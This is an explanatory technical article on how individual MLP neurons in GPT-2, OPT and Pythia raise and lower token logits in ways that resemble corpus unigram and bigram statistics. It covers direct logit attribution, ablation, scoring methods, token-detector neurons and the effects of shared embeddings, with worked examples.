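# Neurons whose output effects match corpus unigram and bigram statistics in language models

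## What does one neuron contribute to a prediction of the next token?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. The model contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, each of which can raise the scores of some tokens and lower the scores of others. In 2023 and 2024, researchers described neurons whose pattern of raising and lowering scores resembles simple counts from the training text, such as how common each word is or which word usually follows another. A neuron might match a count because training stored that count in its weights, or because counts are a fair first guess about any text, so any good method of prediction ends up near them. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what a single neuron adds to a prediction.

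### Tokens and counts

Tokens are strings from a list that engineers fix before training. OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), uses a list of 50,257. OpenAI built the list with byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and splits rare words into pieces. A space is usually part of the token that follows it, so a common word has several versions, each with its own token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "on", which has four tokens because it can appear with or without a capital and with or without a leading space.

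A corpus is the body of text that a model trains on. Its unigram distribution is how often each token occurs, regardless of context. The bigram distribution of a given token is how often each token comes right after it. For example, the corpus "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept" has ten tokens if each word is one token. "The" occurs three times, so its unigram probability is 0.3. "Cat" has 0.2, and the other five words have 0.1 each. "Cat" follows "the" twice and "mat" follows it once, so the bigram distribution of "the" is 2/3 for "cat", 1/3 for "mat" and zero for everything else.

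Both distributions leave out most of the information in the text. In this corpus, "mat" always follows "on the" and "cat" always follows "and the", but the bigram counts for "the" combine the two cases. Real bigram tables are much larger, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

### From text to probabilities

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers with the same design. Suppose the input ends in "sat on the". The model first looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, W_E, and adds a second vector for the token's position. In the smallest GPT-2, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. The result is the start of a running sum at each position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer in GPT-2 updates this sum twice, each time computing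 something from the current sum and adding the result back. First, attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone, so information about "on" can reach the position of "the" only through attention.

After the last layer the model normalises the sum: it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector for each token of the vocabulary. Out comes one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

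p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding d to one token's logit multiplies its numerator by exp(d), so the ratio of its probability to that of any other token grows by the same factor. Adding 0.69 doubles the ratio. The probability grows by a smaller factor because all the probabilities must sum to one. For example, adding 1 to the logit of a token at 10% raises its probability to about 23%, whereas multiplying by exp(1) would give 27%. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

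Elhage and colleagues also considered a transformer with no layers. Its logits depend only on the current token, through the product W_U W_E, so the best it can do is approximate the logarithm of the bigram distribution. Every transformer has this direct path from embedding to unembedding, and it often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama". So even where a neuron matches a bigram distribution, the model has at least one other place to store the same information.

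### One neuron's share

The MLP in each layer consists of neurons that work side by side, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and 36,864 over its twelve layers. A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, a bias b, and a vector of output weights, w_out. Both vectors are as long as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream x, adds the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

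a = σ(w_in · x + b)

A neuron's input weights determine when it activates, and its activation is a number a. The MLP then adds a times the neuron's output weights, w_out, to the residual stream, and this product is the neuron's whole output.

Because the stream is a sum, its final state is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs added along the way, including one term a·w_out for each neuron. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products, so each term has its own share of the logits. For one neuron that share is

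direct logit contribution = a·(W_U w_out)

which is a list with one number per token. For a single token t with unembedding vector u_t, the number is a times the dot product of u_t and w_out. Ferrando and colleagues call the method direct logit attribution, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it for whole layers and attention heads.

The part in brackets, W_U w_out, depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input once training ends. Context affects only the activation a, which scales the list and flips its sign when a is negative. One can therefore compute W_U w_out without running the model on any text, as Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) do in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, and compare it with counts from a corpus.

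Suppose the stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "mat" and (−1, 0) for "sat". A neuron with output weights (0.5, 0) and an activation of 2 adds (1, 0) to the stream. This adds 1 to the logit of "cat", 0 to that of "mat" and −1 to that of "sat". If the three logits were equal before, the probabilities change from 33% each to 67% for "cat", 24% for "mat" and 9% for "sat", so "mat" is about a quarter less likely even though its logit hasn't changed.

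Gurnee and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation because it leaves out the final normalisation. One can fold the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean into W_U beforehand. Division by the standard deviation is harder to include, because the divisor depends on the whole stream and so, slightly, on the neuron itself. Treating the divisor as a constant gives the right pattern across tokens, with every entry off by the same factor. This is harmless for most neurons, but a few affect the prediction mainly by changing the divisor, and the formula captures almost none of their effect.

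### Effects that pass through other layers

A neuron in an early layer also changes the input of every layer after it. Quirke and colleagues define its direct effect as the change it makes to the output along the residual stream, skipping all later layers. Its indirect effect is the rest, which passes through later attention and MLP layers. The total effect is the change in the output when one changes the neuron and lets everything after it respond. To isolate the direct effect, they record the activations of the later layers in a normal run, then change the neuron in a second run while holding those layers at their recorded values, and measure how the output changes.

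One neuron in Pythia 70M, a small model, activates on German text. Disabling it raised the model's error on German by more than 10%. Part of this increase was direct, because the neuron's output weights raise the scores of tokens that are frequent in German. The rest was indirect, because later layers continue certain common German sequences only when this neuron is active. The neuron's direct logit contribution measures only the direct effect.

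They disabled the neuron by mean ablation, which fixes an activation at its average value over some sample of text. If the toy neuron above has an average activation of 0.5, ablating it when its activation is 2 lowers its contribution to "cat" from 1 to 0.25. Setting the activation to zero would also remove this average contribution, which other components may rely on. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model away from the activations it has on natural text. The sample matters too. Quirke and colleagues used the German neuron's average on English text, so the ablation removed the signal that the text was German.

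The effect of an ablation can be measured by the change in cross-entropy loss, the change in entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes the result. In the toy case, if "cat" is the right answer, the neuron cuts the loss from 1.10 to 0.41 and the entropy from 1.10 to 0.83, in natural logarithms. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the KL divergence to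 track how close a model's prediction is to the unigram distribution of its corpus.

Both the direct contribution and ablation can mislead when used alone. The direct contribution is accurate only if whatever a component adds stays in the stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components erase what an earlier one added, so the method credits the earlier component with an influence on the output that it no longer has. Ablation can instead understate what a component normally does, because later layers sometimes compensate for its absence, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss under the name self-repair. Neurons in the last layer largely avoid both problems because no later layer can erase or replace their output, which is why Stolfo and colleagues study only that layer.

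### GPT-2, OPT and Pythia

Most of the evidence on neurons whose effects match corpus counts comes from three families of models, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's models, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes those of a team mostly at the research group EleutherAI.

| Family | Parameters | Activation function | Training text | Can outsiders count it? |
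|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.56 billion | GELU | WebText, 40 GB | No, only a proxy |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | ReLU | About 180 billion tokens from several datasets | Only by rebuilding the mixture |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | GELU | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens | Yes |

The GPT-2 sizes are the ones OpenAI gave when it released the models. The figures in the original paper are slightly lower, at 117 million to 1.54 billion parameters.

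The activation function determines whether a neuron can subtract its output weights as well as add them. OPT uses ReLU, which returns zero for any negative input, so an OPT neuron either adds nothing or adds a positive multiple of its output weights. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17, so a neuron that looks inactive in these models may still subtract a small multiple of its output weights.

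Comparing a neuron with corpus counts requires a corpus, and the model families differ most in how available their training data is. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI stated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the dataset, and later published only a subset. Researchers who want counts for GPT-2 therefore use a public imitation such as OpenWebText. Gurnee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying replicas of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained on OpenWebText from different random starting points. OPT's component datasets were public, but Meta did not distribute the assembled corpus.

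Pythia is the cleanest case for comparing neurons with corpus statistics. Its corpus, introduced in *The Pile* (2021), holds 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Biderman and colleagues trained every model size on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, from random initialization to the end of training. A count over the whole corpus is still slightly off, because the Pile has 334 billion tokens and training stopped at about 300 billion, so the models may not have been trained on part of it. The team supplies a tool that reproduces the exact batches. Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used Pythia to check whether a pattern in GPT-2's output weights was only a by-product of the shared matrix.

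All these models are small and weak by 2026 standards. Researchers still use them (OPT, for instance, in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025)) because anyone can download their weights and, with Pythia, follow a neuron through training and count tokens in the training text. Many stronger models also have open weights, but without the training text, researchers can only guess how a neuron's effects compare with corpus counts.

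Newer designs differ inside the MLP. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a decoder with gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed separately from the residual stream. Neuron outputs are still added to the stream, so the formula for the direct logit contribution still applies, using the new activation. Experiments are needed to determine whether gated models contain the same kinds of neuron.

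## How can a neuron's effect be compared with counts from a corpus?

A neuron's direct logit contribution, the unigram distribution, and the bigram distribution of any given token are each a list with one number per vocabulary token. One can therefore measure how similar a neuron's list is to a list of counts. Choosing the counts is the hard part, because the same neuron can closely resemble one list and look like the opposite of another.

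### Finding the trigger

A bigram distribution gives the frequencies of the tokens that follow one particular token, so the comparison starts with finding which tokens activate the neuron. In OPT an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so a neuron is either active or not. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than five million tokens through OPT models and recorded the current token whenever a neuron was active. They selected neurons for which five or fewer tokens covered at least 95% of the activations. Of those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the time, then checked that these still covered 95% of its activations. This rule excludes neurons that respond to "weather" only in some contexts and neurons that respond to "weather" and hundreds of other words, neither of which could be fairly compared with a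 single row of bigram counts.

GPT-2 neurons almost never output exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a proposed trigger explains:

1 − [(1 − β)·σ²(v | y = 0) + β·σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation across a long text, y is 1 where the proposed trigger is present and 0 elsewhere, β is the share of positions where y is 1, and σ² is the variance. If the activation is 2 on every "weather" and 0 everywhere else, it doesn't vary within either group, so the score is 1. A trigger unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

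### Three targets

Suppose the trigger is token a, and b is any token that might come next. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the neuron's effect on them has to be compared with the logarithms of the counts.

The simplest target is log p(b), the logarithm of the unigram distribution, which ignores the trigger. Stolfo and colleagues computed this vector from the Pile and used it in ablation experiments on Pythia 410M. A neuron that matches this vector makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, whatever the current token is.

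Another target is log p(b|a), the logarithm of the trigger's bigram distribution. This is the right target if the neuron has to produce the whole bigram prediction by itself. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on synthetic text of 65 different characters, in which most character pairs followed fixed bigram probabilities. They suggest that its one linear feed-forward layer learns these pairs. Such a layer could store them as

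W = Σ log p(b|a) · u_b e_aᵀ

where the sum runs over all pairs, e_a is the embedding of a and u_b is the unembedding vector of b. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, multiplying W by e_a returns the row for a and almost nothing from other rows. The unembedding then turns that row into the logits log p(b|a).

In a full-sized model the neuron has help. The learned shift in GPT-2's final normalisation, for instance, adds the same vector to every prediction, and this vector could supply the unigram distribution at no extra cost. The neuron would then only have to supply the difference:

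log p(b|a) − log p(b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

The shift from unigram to bigram is positive for tokens that are more common after a token *a* than elsewhere, and negative for tokens that are less common there. Computational linguists call this shift pointwise mutual information. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this measure to select strongly associated word pairs, such as "social security", and then tests whether a model's internal features detect them.

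### Centring and scoring

Since a constant added to every logit has no effect, one first subtracts the average from each list. With n for the centred neuron list and t for the centred target, two common scores are

cosine = Σ n·t / √(Σ n² · Σ t²)

slope = Σ n·t / Σ t²

The cosine of two centred lists is their ordinary correlation. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the size of the effect, so it can be computed from W_U w_out alone. The slope measures how much of the target the neuron supplies, so it requires the neuron's typical activation on its trigger and the divisor of the final normalisation. Top-k overlap is a cruder score that counts how many of the k tokens the neuron raises most are also among the k highest entries of the target, and it leaves out the tokens the neuron lowers.

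### A worked example

Suppose a model has only four tokens in its vocabulary and a neuron that activates on "weather". The numbers in this example are invented, but OPT-66B, the largest model Voita and colleagues studied, has a real neuron for "weather" whose most promoted tokens include "patterns" and "conditions".

| | the | is | forecast | patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
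| Probability after "weather" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neuron's contribution | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| log p(b), centred | 0.93 | 0.42 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| log p(b\|a), centred | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| Shift, centred | −1.73 | −0.12 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Neuron, centred | −0.85 | −0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The scores are as follows.

| Target | Cosine | Slope | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
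| Log unigram | −0.92 | −0.72 | 0 of 2 |
| Log bigram | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 of 2 |
| Shift from unigram to bigram | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2 of 2 |

Comparing this neuron only with the unigram distribution would suggest that it suppresses common words. Its effect matches the log bigram for words following "weather" well but imperfectly. It matches the shift almost exactly, at half the strength. The top token alone can't distinguish the log bigram from the shift, because "forecast" ranks first in both.

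The best description depends on what the model would predict without the neuron. If the other parts of the model gave each token 25%, adding the neuron's numbers would produce 9%, 21%, 42% and 28%, fairly close to the bigram distribution. If the other parts gave the unigram distribution, the result would be 26%, 35%, 23% and 16%, roughly halfway from the unigram to the bigram distribution. Doubling the activation would then give 10%, 30%, 41% and 18%, nearly the bigram distribution.

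Whether a neuron moves the prediction toward the unigram distribution depends on the rest of the model as well as the sign of the neuron's score. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 410M whose output weights point against the frequency direction, so it makes common tokens less likely. Raising its activation still moves the prediction closer to the unigram distribution. They infer that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron reduces this excess.

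### What counts as a high score

A cosine of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the cosines of unrelated neurons. Every neuron's list in the smallest GPT-2 is a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of W_U, so chance cosines can reach about 0.04 even if W_U treats all directions alike, and more if a few directions dominate. If a list's 50,257 entries were independent random numbers, its cosine with a fixed target would typically be only about 0.004. Other neurons from the same layer are therefore a better baseline than random numbers. The maximum possible cosine is also limited, because no neuron can match the part of a target that lies outside the span of those 768 columns.

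However, random neurons don't control for token frequency. Suppose the four tokens in the toy corpus follow "and" with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The "weather" neuron has a cosine of 0.75 with the shift for "and", although it never activates on that word. This is because both shifts subtract log p(b), which tends to lower common tokens and raise rare ones. The log bigram has the opposite problem. A neuron that only added log p(b) to every prediction would have a cosine of 0.77 with the log bigram of "and", even though it contains no information about "and".

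Whole models show the same effect. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked the KL divergence between models' predictions and bigram distributions during training. The divergence fell early on, but mostly because the models were learning unigram frequencies, which also brought their predictions closer to the bigram distributions.

Shuffling the triggers deals with this. One compares the neuron's score on its own trigger's row with its scores on the rows of many other tokens, preferably ones about as common as the trigger. Fitting the neuron's list with log p(b) and log p(b|a) together also avoids choosing a target in advance. The "weather" neuron gets coefficients of about −0.47 and 0.53, close to the equal and opposite pair that defines the shift. A neuron whose effects matched only unigram frequency would get a bigram coefficient of zero.

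### The key-value memory study

The best-known test of whether neurons promote what follows their triggers used a much simpler score. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each neuron works like a memory entry. Its input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that promotes whatever tends to follow that pattern. Later work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description.

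"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 65,536 neurons, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each neuron, the study found the opening stretch of a training sentence that activated the neuron most. It then multiplied the neuron's output weights by the output embedding matrix and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that came next in that sentence.

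The agreement rate was almost zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11, to 3.5%. Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004%, the rate for a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000. That baseline is very easy to beat, because "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, and a method that guessed "the" for every neuron might do about as well as 3.5%. Their printed examples include neurons that correctly promote rarer words, such as "jail" and "extratropical", so common words can't explain every agreement. But they give no frequency baseline to show how many agreements common words do explain.

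Agreement was higher among neurons that strongly favoured one token. Geva and colleagues took the 100 neurons whose top token had the highest probability, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16, and looked at the 50 texts that activated each one most. For 46 of the neurons, the top token came next in at least one of the 50 texts. How often it did so varied widely, from 92% of the texts for a neuron that promotes "part" to only 4% for one that promotes "jail".

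The test uses only one token from each neuron's list and, in its main version, one continuation from the corpus, so it can't show whether the rest of the list follows the counts. It may therefore miss most of what a layer does. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports removing the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2. On the group of tokens where this MLP mattered most, removing it changed the prediction by a KL divergence of 0.414, but the MLP had raised the probability of the correct token by a factor of only 1.15 on average.

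Extending the test to bigrams raises another difficulty. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to describe what activated 160 of the neurons. In layers 1 to 9 the triggers were mostly shallow patterns, often a shared last word, while in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. So the neurons with single-word triggers, which are best suited to comparison with a bigram row, were mostly in the layers where the promoted tokens made little sense. This may be because, as Geva and colleagues suggest, the lower layers don't use the same vector space as the output. If so, multiplying their output weights by the unembedding matrix would give the wrong list of promoted tokens.

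### Shared embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that "weather" adds to the residual stream at the start is also used at the end to score "weather" as the next token. If a "weather" neuron lowers that score, it may be predicting that the word won't repeat, which would agree with the bigram counts because words rarely follow themselves. Or it may be removing the current token's embedding, which would otherwise stay in the stream and raise the score of "weather" again. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of OPT's token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. It is sensible to leave the trigger and its variants out of both the neuron's list and the corpus list, and check whether the match remains.

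Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that a matrix shared between input and output resembles a separate output matrix more than a separate input matrix. They compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open model, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the separate output matrix and 0.525 with the separate input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo, which shares its matrix at this size, with Pythia, which doesn't, gave 0.637 and 0.507. The cause seems to be that about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix early in training came from the output side.

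The matrix that GPT-2 shares between input and output is mainly an output matrix, which supports using W_U w_out in that model. The support is weaker for early layers. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, which learns a linear translation from each layer's vectors to the output space, and measured how far the translated predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 with separate ones. The evidence comes from single training runs, and the two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data.

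The Pythia models allow a more direct check because they don't share the matrix. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their analysis of output weights on five of them, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same pattern as in GPT-2, so sharing the matrix can't fully explain it. For early layers in any model, one could also pass a neuron's output weights through the tuned lens translation before multiplying by W_U. The result would roughly estimate the neuron's effect after later layers have acted on it, rather than its direct logit contribution.

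Token frequency affects W_U even when the matrices are separate. A neuron's effect on a token is proportional to the length of that token's unembedding vector, and Lopardo and colleagues found that these lengths vary with frequency. In both OLMo runs after 10,000 steps, the lengths grew with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shrank for the most common tokens. A neuron unrelated to frequency can therefore produce a list with a frequency pattern. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this in some of their statistics by taking the cosine between the neuron's output weights and each token's vector, which discards the lengths. But these cosines are not logits, so they don't measure how much the neuron changes a prediction.

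### Problems with the counts

Most possible pairs of tokens never occur in a corpus, so the logarithms of their counts are minus infinity. The standard fix is to add one to every pair's count. For a trigger that occurs 10,000 times, this would add 50,257 imaginary followers, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is about five times the number of real ones.

Pairs that occur once are also a problem. In a corpus of a billion tokens, a rare token might appear once, by chance after a trigger that appears 100,000 times. Its probability is one in a billion overall and one in 100,000 after the trigger, so its shift is log 10,000, or 9.2. "Forecast" after "weather" had a shift of 1.39 in the example above. A few such chance pairs can dominate a cosine, because the formula squares every entry. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* guards against them with a minimum count. Out of 30.9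 million pair types in a billion tokens of web text, it keeps the 11,614 that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough contrasting examples, then selects the 1,500 with the highest mutual information. The same filter would make a neuron's score more reliable, but the score would then cover only a small part of the neuron's list.

Spelling variants distort both sides of the comparison. The "weather" neuron in OPT-66B responds to four tokens, with and without a capital and a leading space, so the counts it is compared with should include all four. The neuron may also strongly promote a variant such as "Forecast" without a space because its vector resembles that of " forecast", although it almost never comes after "weather". A strict top-k overlap counts this as a miss. A single token can also have several uses. Gurnee and colleagues show that "an" can be a word, the start of "anagram" or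 the middle of "gigantism", and that neurons differ in how they respond to these uses. A neuron that activates only on the article should be compared with counts from those occurrences alone.

Researchers often count words in a substitute corpus instead of the model's training text. This is unavoidable for GPT-2, but they also do it for Pythia, whose training text they could count. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) uses web text from the OSCAR collection for both model families in its search for small sets of parameters that reproduce bigram predictions. Pythia's training text, the Pile, contains a lot of computer code and scientific writing, in which a word such as "import" or "cell" is followed by different words than on an ordinary web page. A neuron's low score against web counts might therefore be due to the mismatched corpus rather than the neuron.

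### What researchers have compared so far

No published study seems to have scored neurons one by one against a full table of bigram counts. Most of the evidence is lists of the tokens that a neuron raises or lowers most, which readers judge by eye. The main exception is the work of Stolfo and colleagues, which uses a full vector of counts, but only for unigrams.

To test the German neuron in Pythia 70M, Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens from German parliamentary text and the 200 most frequent from English parliamentary text. They dropped the tokens that were on both lists and averaged the neuron's direct effect over the 188 left on each. The average effect was strongly positive for the German tokens and close to zero for the English ones. The neuron therefore favours common German tokens as a group, but the averages don't show whether its effect is largest for the most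 common ones.

The closest thing to a comparison with a full bigram table concerns whole weight matrices. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived a formula for what a transformer without MLPs learns in its first training steps. Its output matrix should be proportional to

B(a, b) = p(a)·p(b|a) − p(a)/|V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This target uses probabilities rather than logarithms. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/|V|, so the first updates are proportional to the difference between the true probability and that value. For the "weather" neuron in the example, it gives a cosine of 0.85.

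Im and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine between the learned output matrix and the formula stayed above 0.998 for all 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, the cosines for all the matrices they tracked were still above 0.7 at the end. They also examined Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLPs, using counts from OpenWebText and then from a second web corpus. Its weights don't map directly onto pairs of tokens, so they compared the similarities between tokens in each layer with those predicted by the formulas for early training. The agreement was very strong early in training and weakened later, starting in the lower layers. Because the method treats each layer's output as a whole, it can't show which neurons are responsible for the agreement.

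## Which neurons respond to a single token or a fixed sequence, and what do they promote?

Token detectors are the easiest neurons to compare with corpus counts. They activate almost only on one token, so one row of the bigram table covers nearly everything they respond to. Researchers have found them in the early layers of OPT and GPT-2, but know far more about what activates them than about how they affect the model's predictions.

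### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample of over five million tokens came from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics exercises and computer code. They counted a neuron as a detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it responded to those tokens at least 95% of the time they occurred.

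The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000. Each layer mostly covers tokens that no earlier layer covers, which Voita and colleagues compare to a division of labour. About four fifths of OPT's vocabulary has no detector, so the model must predict what follows most tokens in some other way.

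The count is rough for rare tokens. Five million tokens is only about 100 per vocabulary entry, and most entries occur much less often than that because a few words are so common. A token that occurs ten times fails the 95% test if the neuron is inactive on one occurrence, while a token that occurs three times needs only three activations to pass.

Larger models have more detectors. In the smaller models, the number per layer rises with depth and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. The 350-million-parameter model shows no sign of this specialisation. It applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before, and this difference may determine whether single neurons are this easy to interpret.

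The layers with detectors also contain many neurons that seem inactive. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a sample of over 20 million tokens, although some may have triggers too rare to appear in it. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly process words and short phrases, which are few enough for some to have their own neuron in a large model, while later layers process meanings, which far outnumber the neurons.

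An appendix extends the search to longer sequences. A neuron counts as a trigram detector if up to 50 three-token sequences pass the same two 95% tests. Again, larger models have more of these detectors, and each layer covers mostly new sequences. The number of covered trigrams jumps at 30 billion parameters. For two-token sequences, the appendix reports only how many account for 95% of a neuron's activations, and this number is also lower in larger models.

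Some of the trigram detectors may be token detectors. A word that occurs 40 times in the sample can end at most 40 different trigrams, so a neuron that responds only to this word, whatever comes before it, would pass the trigram test. Ruling this out requires checking that the neuron stays inactive when the same word follows other words. The appendix covers only what activates these neurons, not whether they promote the tokens that usually follow their sequences.

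### What the detectors promote

For token detectors, Voita and colleagues listed the tokens that each neuron's output weights raise and lower most. These are three of their examples from the largest model.

| Layer | Triggers | Most promoted | Among the most suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title" and variants | "holder", "holders", "Shot", "sponsor" | "title", "titles", "category" |
| 5 | "weather" and variants | "patterns", "conditions", "pattern", "condition", "proof" | "antry", "bart", "weather" |
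| 10 | "school" and variants | "girl", "boy", "House", "district" | "school", "schools" |

Most of the promoted tokens are plausible continuations. Some are separate words, as in "weather patterns" and "school district", and others complete a longer word, as in "weatherproof", "schoolgirl" and "titleholder". A bigram table includes both kinds because it counts pairs of adjacent tokens, whether or not they belong to the same word.

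The "weather" neuron's scores are 0.11 for "patterns", 0.10 for "conditions" and "pattern", 0.08 for "condition" and 0.07 for "proof". At an activation of 1, and ignoring the final normalisation, a score of 0.11 would make "patterns" about 12% more likely relative to a token with a score of 0. The neuron's typical activation on "weather" could be much higher or lower than 1, so its real effect is unknown.

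The neuron's lowest scores give an idea of the noise. "Antry" and "bart", two word fragments with no obvious connection to weather, score −0.08, and "weather" itself scores −0.07. If arbitrary fragments can reach a magnitude of 0.08, the score for "proof" could be a coincidence, and only the top three promoted tokens clearly stand out. The neuron is also in layer 5 of 64, so many later layers can change what it adds.

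The examples therefore support only the claim that some detectors strongly promote a few tokens that often follow their triggers. The lists include only a few of the roughly 50,000 scores for each neuron, and Voita and colleagues did not compare the scores with corpus counts.

### Why detectors suppress their own triggers

Voita and colleagues were more surprised by the suppressed tokens. The output weights of over 80% of token detectors point away from the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half for random weights. In the published version of the study, they describe each update as pointing towards likely next tokens and away from the current one. Earlier work had looked only at promoted tokens and assumed that later additions to the residual stream gradually obscure the current token. Voita and colleagues argue instead that the model explicitly removes it.

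A simpler explanation is that the neurons match the corpus, where words seldom follow themselves. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the OPT detectors this way, as neurons that suppress repetitions.

OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the two explanations are hard to separate. To predict that "weather" won't repeat, the model has to cancel the word's own embedding.

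A rough calculation suggests that this cancelling matters much more than the corpus statistics alone. Suppose "weather" makes up one in 10,000 tokens and never follows itself. If the rest of the model gave it its unigram probability, suppressing it completely would reduce the loss at that position by only 0.0001. But if the leftover embedding raised its logit by 8, the model would give "weather" a 23% chance of coming next, which would raise the loss by 0.26. Training would then strongly favor neurons that point away from their triggers, mostly because of the architecture.

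Tokens that often follow themselves, such as "very" and "ha", would make a good test. A neuron that matched the corpus should raise the score of such a trigger, or at least lower it less, while a neuron that removed used information should lower it as much as any other trigger's. Voita and colleagues don't say whether the remaining fifth of detectors are the ones with repeating triggers.

In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, one can also compare a detector's output weights with the trigger's embedding and unembedding vectors. Weights that point against the embedding would indicate that the neuron removes the input, while weights that point against the unembedding vector would indicate that it predicts the word won't repeat.

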